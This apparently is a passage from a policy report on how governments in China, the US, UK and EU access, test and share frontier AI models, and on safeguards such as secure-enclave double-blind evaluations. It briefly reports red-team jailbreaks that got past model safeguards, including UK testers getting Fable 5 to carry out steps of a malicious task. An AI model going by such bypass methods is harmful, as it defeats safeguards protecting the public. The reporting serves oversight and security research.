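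Other scholars think the wording matters much less than the Communist Party's power. Donald Clarke of George Washington University found Zhong Lun's opinion unconvincing, but his main objection was that law does not constrain the Chinese state. He described China as "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power", according to *Huawei* (2019), a blog post about his analysis. Carlsson similarly thinks companies struggle to resist officials because of power and custom, and that the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens. Cohen wrote in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that China's secret police can ignore any law when they want to.

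In U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke gave the example of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, who had plenty of money for lawyers but disappeared from public view for several months after criticising financial regulators. Clarke added that Chinese judges often put avoiding social disruption ahead of applying the law, so a company could not count on a court to protect it.

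Daum's reading of the law's text is more convincing than Clarke and Carlsson's, but they make the better argument about what would happen if officials approached a developer. Even Daum accepts that a company would struggle to resist a direct request. If so, repealing Article 7 would do little to protect Chinese developers. The article is also poor evidence that any particular company has handed something over, because it shows only that officials could ask.

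### The allegations about DeepSeek

The most serious public allegation against a Chinese AI developer came from an unnamed senior official at the US State Department in June 2025. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025), the official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. This support went "above and beyond" letting them use its openly published models. The official also made more specific claims:

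- DeepSeek shared user information and statistics with China's surveillance apparatus.
- Procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times.
- DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions.

Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy or about separate claims that the company had evaded American chip controls.

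The procurement records would be weak evidence even if they were genuine. A military laboratory that wanted computers to run DeepSeek's published weights might well name the company in a tender without DeepSeek knowing. Technology services would be more significant, because DeepSeek would have had to provide them itself. But if it did so willingly, as the official claimed, this was cooperation, like Anthropic's reported work with the NSA, rather than appropriation. The allegations do not include any order under the Intelligence Law.

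### Controls on researchers and acquisitions

Reports about travel are further evidence that China controls AI developers' staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans as bargaining chips, according to another Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* then cited insiders who said DeepSeek's model developers had to surrender their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the government had imposed this rule. Officials in DeepSeek's home province were also screening potential investors before letting them meet its managers.

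By May 2026 the controls had reportedly spread to other private companies, including Alibaba. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, cites a Bloomberg report that people doing important AI work needed official approval to go abroad. Beijing had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state companies, but it had not previously involved itself so deeply in private AI companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described the restrictions as informal and said employers were collecting employees' passports. In September, the Slovenian article *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (Monitor, 2026) reported that researchers' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short private trips.

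Those accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, but China has also adopted formal rules. From September 15, 2026, officials could bar people from leaving the country on suspicion of "violating export control or technology trade rules" in ways that might threaten industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the rules alarmed ordinary citizens as well as foreign businesses. The rules cover more than AI, but a researcher who shared an unreleased model with a foreign company would be an obvious target. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that China and the United States had recently accused each other of stealing technology.

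The clearest case of control over a company is Manus, an AI business that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Nusca reports that in April 2026 Chinese officials told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China. Clarke distinguishes between having legal jurisdiction over a company and being able to put pressure on it. A government that can detain a company's founders can put considerable pressure on it, so legal arguments about foreign subsidiaries may offer little protection.

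The Manus order let China decide who could own the company, but there is no public evidence that officials took its technology. Similarly, holding a researcher's passport keeps knowledge in the country without giving an intelligence agency a copy of any model. The documented measures therefore give China control over a developer's people and business dealings, but claims of secret access to models remain unproven.

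### What open weights change

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. The Intelligence Law hardly matters for these models, because a Chinese military laboratory can download and adapt them without an order or the developer's help, as can the NSA.

An unreleased model may be more capable than the published one, and an agency that got it early could use it before foreign rivals had anything similar. The agency could also look for weaknesses that it could still exploit after release, when companies abroad had built products on the model. The developer's unpublished training methods and the researchers who devised them might be even more valuable to the agency, which would help explain the travel restrictions.

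User data is another possible target. When people use DeepSeek's own app, the company receives their questions and any documents they upload. USCC's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report by a US congressional commission, concluded that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to hand over data they have collected from foreigners. A hospital that runs the published weights on its own computers avoids this risk because it does not have to send DeepSeek any data.

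The state may also want to influence whether developers publish model weights. Open models make foreign companies more dependent on Chinese technology, but they also let American agencies and competitors study it. If a future model were unusually good at hacking, Chinese intelligence agencies might want it kept secret for the same reason the NSA wanted to see American code-breaking discoveries first. Officials could stop publication with a private request, and outsiders would see only that the company had decided not to release the weights.

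### China, the United States and Britain compared

| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assist | General duty on all organisations and citizens, plus specific duties on networks and data | Duties under specific laws, such as Section 702 and the Defense Production Act | Duties on telecoms operators under warrants and notices, plus emergency powers |
| Secrecy of requests | People must protect intelligence secrets they learn | Section 702 directives are secret, but many other orders can become public | Recipients of notices must keep them secret |
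| Judicial review | Complaints to the authorities, with no known court challenge to an intelligence request | Companies can go to court, though state secrets can block some claims | A judicial commissioner approves notices, and a tribunal hears complaints |
| Refusing in public | No known case of a company refusing and staying in China | Apple and Anthropic have both done so | Apple withdrew an encryption feature after a reported notice |

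Some people argue that China is not unusual in requiring companies to help with state security. Eva Dou, who wrote a book about Huawei, said in an interview that technology companies must meet their governments' security requirements in China, the United States and elsewhere (quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, 2025). She is right about the basic duty to assist, and China and the United States both keep some demands secret. American penalties can also be heavier. In 2008 the US government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day under the predecessor of Section 702, far more than China's Data Security Law allows for refusing to help.

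The claim that Chinese and American companies are in equivalent positions is wrong about their ability to challenge government demands in court and refuse them publicly. Yang found no public example of a company rejecting a Chinese intelligence request, other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked not to be named, said that China "does not have such a litigation path" and contrasted this with Microsoft's successful appeal against an American demand for emails stored in Dublin. Congress later undid that victory by requiring companies to produce data held abroad, but Microsoft had been able to fight the government openly.

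In 2026, Anthropic's executives publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued. The government blacklisted the company, but there is no public sign that it took the executives' passports. A judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. A Chinese chief executive who did the same as Anthropic's could not expect such a ruling.

It is also wrong to treat every Chinese company as a branch of the state. *The Rule of Law in the US-China Tech War* (Callahan and Milhaupt, 2021) describes how President Xi's emphasis on state-owned companies and loyalty to the Party has fuelled American suspicion of Chinese business. That suspicion is understandable, but Dou found that Huawei had resisted becoming too closely tied to Beijing because its founder feared the company would lose its competitive edge. The travel restrictions also suggest that officials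 do not trust AI researchers to put the state's interests first.

Some American practices are closer to Chinese ones than the table shows. Americans with security clearances must report private trips abroad and often need approval for them, though they agree to this when they apply for a clearance. If the NSA's reported proposal to require clearances for sensitive cryptography became a rule, mathematicians at private AI companies would have to accept similar limits to continue their work.

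The gap is also narrower for models that developers hand over voluntarily. An American developer can refuse to supply a test copy, which a Chinese company might not dare to do. But once the NSA has the copy, the developer has little legal protection beyond its contract.

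## Testing across borders and intelligence sharing

UK AISI has tested many of the leading American models before their release, so a developer's secrets can reach a second government with its own spy agencies. Britain's testing depends on access that the US government can interrupt, as it did in 2026.

### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their new AI institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and share information about models. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, it announced that it would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies, so both developers knew that two governments would be involved.

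The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their report on November 19, about four weeks after the model's release. Each ran its own tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In the American tests, Claude solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. Testers also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public.

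The report on OpenAI's o1 followed on December 18. o1 solved 45 percent of the same exercises, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved.

In both cases the developer received the findings before release, and the public could read a summary afterwards. The reports described the models' capabilities but did not cover what information either government could keep or share. The day after the Claude report came out, the American institute announced the TRAINS taskforce, which included the NSA.

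### UK AISI's work on American models in 2026

The terms of the British institute's access are mostly unpublished. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

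The institute publishes more detailed results, which warn defenders without showing attackers how to carry out an attack. In April it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

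By June ministers were more open. One told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That changed with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on September 1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

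### The path from a British test to the Five Eyes

Suppose the institute's log of a test contains a new way of breaking into email servers. The institute can tell the developer, the server's manufacturer and ministers. Ministers have passed on warnings of this kind in general terms. After the first Mythos results, for example, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once required rare expertise to detect.

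The log could also go to GCHQ, because section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 overrides the institute's duty of confidence. The only public sign of the institute sharing anything this way is the Axios report in April that the NSA's British counterparts had access to the Mythos model through the institute. No public source describes the transfer of a test log.

GCHQ could pass the log to the NSA. The two agencies share intelligence under the UKUSA Agreement of March 1946, whose text they published in 2010. The agreement lets them exchange almost all their work on foreign communications, including code-breaking and information about equipment. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined in the decade after it was signed, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. The group's current arrangements are secret.

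The 1946 wording would fit a flaw in a foreign ministry's email software, since the flaw could help the partners read the ministry's messages, but it fits badly with a measurement of how well an American company's model writes code. The agencies may have newer agreements that cover AI, however, and British law lets GCHQ disclose what it needs to for its own functions. The Investigatory Powers Act's special safeguards for sending intercepted messages overseas would not apply to a log produced with a developer's cooperation, because nobody intercepted it.

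Once the log is in Washington, the developer might find it harder to see than if the NSA had run the test itself. American classification rules give special protection to information that a foreign government supplies in confidence, and they presume that leaking it would damage national security. Intelligence agencies also normally ask the country that supplied a secret before passing it on. The NSA might therefore be unable to share a British record of how Anthropic's own model behaved with Anthropic.

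| Step | Basis | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to UK AISI | Voluntary agreements, mostly unpublished | Published test results |
| UK AISI to its American counterpart | The public memorandum of 2024 | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| UK AISI to GCHQ | Section 19, which permits sharing but does not require it | One report of access to Mythos, none of a shared log |
| GCHQ to the NSA | UKUSA Agreement, with current terms secret | Intelligence sharing in general is well documented, but sharing of test findings is conjecture |
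| Onward to Canada, Australia and New Zealand | The same secret arrangements | Joint public advice on AI security, but sharing of test findings is conjecture |

The most worrying possibility for a developer is that the NSA could get from GCHQ what the developer had refused to give it directly. This would matter less to the five companies with agreements in Washington, because those agreements already let evaluators from other American agencies take part in tests.

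Agencies also have a good defensive reason to share findings. If a model can break into equipment that hospitals use in all five countries, a British agency that did not warn its allies would leave their patients exposed. The partners have already worked together publicly on AI defence, for example by issuing joint guidance in April 2024 on running AI systems securely. A rule that blocked all onward sharing would also block warnings to hospitals. The developer is mainly concerned about the details of how its model succeeded, which these warnings can usually leave out.

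### Whether the June order cut off the British institute

The US government can also prevent a British test. Its June 12 export order, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, made no exception for allied governments.

The institute almost certainly lost access, though neither government appears to have confirmed it. Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption within days. The partial exemption of June 26 went only to American organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign AI safety institutes among those whose access the United States had restricted. The minister's statement to the Lords on June 16 does not contradict this, because it concerned access before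 the models' release. British testers may have received a private exception, but there is no public sign of one.

On June 9, just before the order, the head of the institute's red team, Xander Davies, wrote that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish whether this influenced the Commerce Department. Amazon's jailbreak report is the better-supported explanation for the order, but developers could still conclude that a foreign tester's public finding might get them into trouble with their own government.

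### The request of September 2026

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites Politico's original report and a British official's confirmation to Bloomberg. Two days before Politico's story, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request covered those models too, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

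Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. One official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The British institute's early access to Fable and GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American testers had already finished with both.

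Anthropic appears to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to American organisations and promised to work with the government on adding foreign partners. The company had recently refused Washington and lost two models to an export order. ITPro reported that Anthropic had offered the US government expanded early access to get the June controls lifted, but Nextgov's account of the settlement did not mention this offer.

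On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the two companies in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). If the report is right, British access depends on the goodwill of an administration that had changed its position twice in about a month.

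The written rules might settle the matter, but they are secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear, two days after the reported reversal, whether the framework under Executive Order 14409 prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order does not specify whether a foreign government can be one of the "other trusted partners" who receive a model after the government's 30-day window. If the British institute counts as one, American testers would go first by design, even without a ban on sharing.

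### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Union has a legal power to examine AI models, which neither Britain nor the United States has given its testing institute. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the act, if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

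Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This is much closer to a purpose limitation than anything in the published American or British rules. But authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

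Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office therefore has no intelligence mission of its own, which should reassure developers. But the act does little to restrain a French or German spy agency that obtains a model by other means.

Article 92 is also of limited use for early warning, because the act covers models that a developer places on the EU market and largely leaves out research and testing before that. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would have struggled to demand access to it. A developer under pressure from the US government could keep a model out of Europe altogether.

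*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Their reluctance is understandable, since a fault found by an AI Office tester can lead to a fine. An institute that relies on voluntary access can offer advice without that threat, but it has to accept a developer's refusal.

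### Europe's attempts to see Mythos

According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the export order ended that access within days. European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian that month to discuss a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, but RUSI found that the meeting was inconclusive.

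In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Testing the older model still helps ENISA judge what attackers might soon be able to do, because other developers tend to catch up, but it gives European defenders less time to prepare than testing the newer one would.

### Germany's new institute

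Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to found the country's own AI security institute, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against German banks. The institute is to assess the risks of advanced models, examine whether Germany's laws are adequate for a crisis and exchange information with other countries, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The news agency report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) states that it had started work in Berlin by the end of August.

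Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe the institute's scope as unsettled and make a case for setting it up as a limited company, which could pay and hire more flexibly than a government office. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks its mandate, its relationship with other agencies and its response to a serious finding matter much more than the contest among four German cities to host it.

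Those choices will also affect whether developers cooperate. Germany could avoid Britain's problem by stating in law which agencies may receive test results and for what purpose. But American developers don't have to give a new German institute their unreleased models, and the US government might object if they did.

### What allies, developers and Washington want

Allied governments want to know how exposed they are to attacks that use frontier AI models. British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so a model that can break into it threatens both. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ reportedly warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI against sensitive infrastructure. A summary of American test results would help, but British testers would still need access to a model to try it against British systems.

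Developers benefit from a second set of skilled testers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity than CAISI. But each additional tester increases the number of people who know how to defeat a model's safeguards, and may also increase the number of copies of the model. Giving testers only query access avoids the extra copies, but more people still read the test logs.

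The American government fears leaks and the loss of its lead. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. His warning supports Washington's caution about spreading access, but excluding British testers would not fix the companies' own security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects the restrictions to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on Irving's former institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

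A short American head start is defensible if officials use it to repair vulnerable systems. Keeping British testers out until after release is harder to justify, because they may find a jailbreak that American testers missed. The British institute has already found several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, according to the developers' own documents. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

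Repeated interruptions also give allies a reason to depend less on American models. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including the defence contractor BAE Systems, plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that other countries may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Anyone can test open-weight models without the US government's permission. According to Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), a member of parliament asked in July how large a lag behind the frontier would be acceptable if the country could not secure continued access.

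## How developers protect themselves and what reforms are proposed

Allied governments can reduce their dependence on Washington by using other models, but American developers cannot easily move out of its reach. These developers rely on technical controls, contracts and, as a last resort, public refusal and lawsuits. Most testing agreements are unpublished, so outsiders often cannot tell which protections a developer has obtained.

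### Controls against copying

Keeping the weights on the developer's own machines is the most effective protection against copying, and it also lets the developer give each tester a named account. If a whole agency shared one login, the developer could not tell whether a tester or someone planning an operation had used the model.

A cap on queries makes distillation harder. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt takes 100 queries. That test would need one million queries, a sixteenth of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers. An agency could tell the developer how many queries it needs without revealing what it will ask.

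Logs are harder to reconcile with secrecy because the records that would expose misuse also contain the test questions, and the NSA cannot send classified questions to an ordinary company server. Civilian testers have a milder version of this problem, since a developer that sees their questions may train its next model on them, even by accident, and inflate the scores. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

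If the agency runs a copy of the model in its own classified facility, its test questions stay secret, but the developer has to trust the agency with the weights. A time limit on the agency's access then helps only if someone can check that the agency has deleted every copy.

### Contract clauses on purpose, retention and sharing

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in June that the details of the protections promised by Executive Order 14409 were still negotiable, and advised developers to examine them carefully before joining. Those details remain secret.

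A clause that limits only the agency's use of the model would leave a large gap, because NSA hackers could still learn from the test log. The clause would also need to cover the model's answers, the log, and any new model trained on them. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has wording that a contract could borrow. Its emergency orders would extend to later models trained "in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of a restricted one.

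A retention clause could set a date for deleting the weights, including backups and modified versions, and require an official to confirm the deletion in writing, though the agency would reasonably want to keep the scores. A sharing clause could name the offices allowed to see the results, while still letting the agency warn software makers about flaws the model finds in their products. In Britain, where section 19 overrides promises of confidentiality, a developer's best protection may be its freedom to withhold the next model.

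### Use limits, refusal and lawsuits

Developers have mostly resisted government control and compulsion through legal and political means. Anthropic publicly refused to drop two limits on military use and sued when the government blacklisted it, with mixed results. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statute to set out a fair process for doing so.

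OpenAI has been more accommodating. It agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

Meta was slower than its competitors to accept testing. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on June 24 that the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for voluntary review. It is unclear whether Meta has signed the agreement since.

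| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Known refusals or objections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Objected to government-limited launches as a long-term default, but accepted one |
| Anthropic | Since August 2024, later renegotiated | Refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Google | Announced in May 2026 | No known refusal |
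| Microsoft | Announced in May 2026 | No known refusal |
| xAI | Announced in May 2026 | No known refusal, and accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work |
| Meta | None announced by late June 2026 | Had not joined the voluntary review by then, for reasons that are not public |

Anthropic's refusal concerned military use of a product it was already selling. No developer is publicly known to have refused a test for fear that an agency would misuse the model. Some may have privately negotiated strict terms, or they may consider misuse a smaller risk than offending the administration.

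### How a test in a protected computing environment works

An agency could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. This could keep the model's weights hidden from the agency and the agency's questions hidden from the developer. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, hardware keeps the operating system out of the enclave's memory, and the enclave disables debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing.

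Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for two organisations that do not want to show each other their secrets. With an intelligence agency as the tester, it would work like this:

1. The developer or the agency starts an enclave on a suitable machine. Hosting it brings only one special power, which is to turn it off.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
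3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint, so neither side sends anything until its own check succeeds.
4. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model over an encrypted connection. The agency sends its questions and scoring code the same way. Inside the enclave, the chip encrypts everything in memory.
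5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide the parts that contain secrets, as long as a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
6. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

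If the two sides need to make their code work together before they can see each other's material, each can supply a mock version, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

The first trial involved staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute but used no secret models or data. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran it in 2024 on a Microsoft cloud machine, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

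*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that Google announced in August 2026. Outside evaluators tested a proprietary Gemini model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context.

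OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. The trial therefore showed that a large developer and a government institute could use the method with material they wanted to protect.

It also left AVERI relying on Google more than the method is meant to require. Google could not easily rebuild the model's code from public components, so evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce some of the system software, and the signed fingerprints were verified by a service belonging to Google, which was both the developer and the cloud provider.

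### Whether it would work for the NSA

An intelligence agency would probably not send classified questions to an enclave in a developer's cloud. It could host the enclave on its own network, but then the developer would worry more about the hardware. Enclaves protect secrets on the assumption that the chip maker and the machine's operator do not work together to break in. The NSA would be the operator, with physical access to the machine and staff whose job is to find flaws in such systems.

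The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. That seems fair here, since an enclave would stop a curious tester from copying the weights to a drive but might not stop a determined team with the evaluating agency's support.

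Model size is another problem, because spreading a model across many chips gives an attacker more to observe. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the amount available in the Google trial. The report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak details of the model, and called for more research.

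The method is also better at preventing copying than at preventing use beyond testing. Suppose the NSA hides a real operational task among its test questions, such as finding a flaw in the email software that a foreign ministry uses. The developer would not know about the task, because it cannot read the question or the answer. Giving the NSA only the scores would prevent this, but testers often need to read the answers to tell whether a model succeeded.

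American officials are studying the approach. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March and listed national security as one reason models, data or tests might have to stay confidential. No public source shows that the NSA has tested a model this way.

### What these safeguards cannot stop

None of these controls prevents the government from using a valid legal power. A developer that has never let its weights leave the building still has them, so an order under the Defense Production Act or an emergency law would go directly to the company. Technical controls can prevent secret copying, so officials must instead make a demand that the company can challenge in court.

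Companies that depend on government contracts can be less willing to resist the government, even when the law is on their side. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for work on the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI plausibly had Anthropic's treatment in mind, though it may simply have wanted the work. Ropes & Gray warns that as more companies join a voluntary scheme, participation can become expected, which leaves those outside it open to informal pressure.

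Some developers also want to help government evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen their models' safeguards, which makes both companies' products safer. But even if a developer freely agrees to let an intelligence agency use its model, citizens may object to what the agency does with it. The public needs legislation because a contract between the developer and the agency cannot protect people who are not party to it.

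### Civilian leadership and outside assessors

One group of reforms would give civilians more of the expertise they need to lead testing, with intelligence agencies advising them on threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a centre for the Commerce Department that would measure AI models, develop benchmarks and identify security risks. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, an independent body that works under a long-term agreement with an agency and can compete with private companies for staff.

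The government already uses this arrangement widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 such centres, sponsored by 12 agencies. It lists recruiting scarce experts and giving objective advice among their presumed benefits.

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes using existing centres, such as those run by the non-profit MITRE and by Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors for the NSA's test. This would be quicker than founding a laboratory, but a strong laboratory at Commerce could eventually give civilians enough expertise to lead classified tests too.

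A civilian lead would reduce, but not eliminate, the opportunities for testers to share a model with colleagues in intelligence. CAISI already lets evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests. Intelligence officers who joined as advisers could still learn how to use the model for their own work, unless a rule denied them access to the material.

### Published criteria, deadlines and inspectors

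Other proposals would keep the current process but give officials less discretion. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so a hospital network or security company could see whether it qualified. Publishing them would make favouritism easier to detect without revealing anything about the classified test.

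De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but argues that a fair process would require officials to describe publicly which abilities make a model subject to review. De Mooy compares this to export rules, which for decades specified the length of encryption keys that needed a licence, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret.

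Under the proposed reforms, a developer could release its model if the government missed its review deadline, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. The developer could also appeal to a different authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials failed to publish this information, the failure would have to be reported to an inspector general or Congress, and continued failures could cause the programme to expire.

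Release by default would be especially useful against informal control. When OpenAI waited to launch GPT-5.6, there was no deadline after which outsiders could call the delay unjustified. A published deadline would make it clear when a "voluntary" review had become a refusal.

De Mooy's proposals focus on whether the government restricts a model fairly. They would do less about secret use, because annual statistics on completed reviews would not show that a tester had kept a copy of the model. To find out, an inspector would need the power to examine the agency's computers and interview its staff.

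### The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would create formal powers to restrict dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. LegiScan listed Obernolte's bill as pending in committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

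The Frontier Act would create a civilian lead at the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a new under secretary would license private organisations to examine the largest developers' safety measures. These verifiers would see unredacted records and have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then restrict the model.

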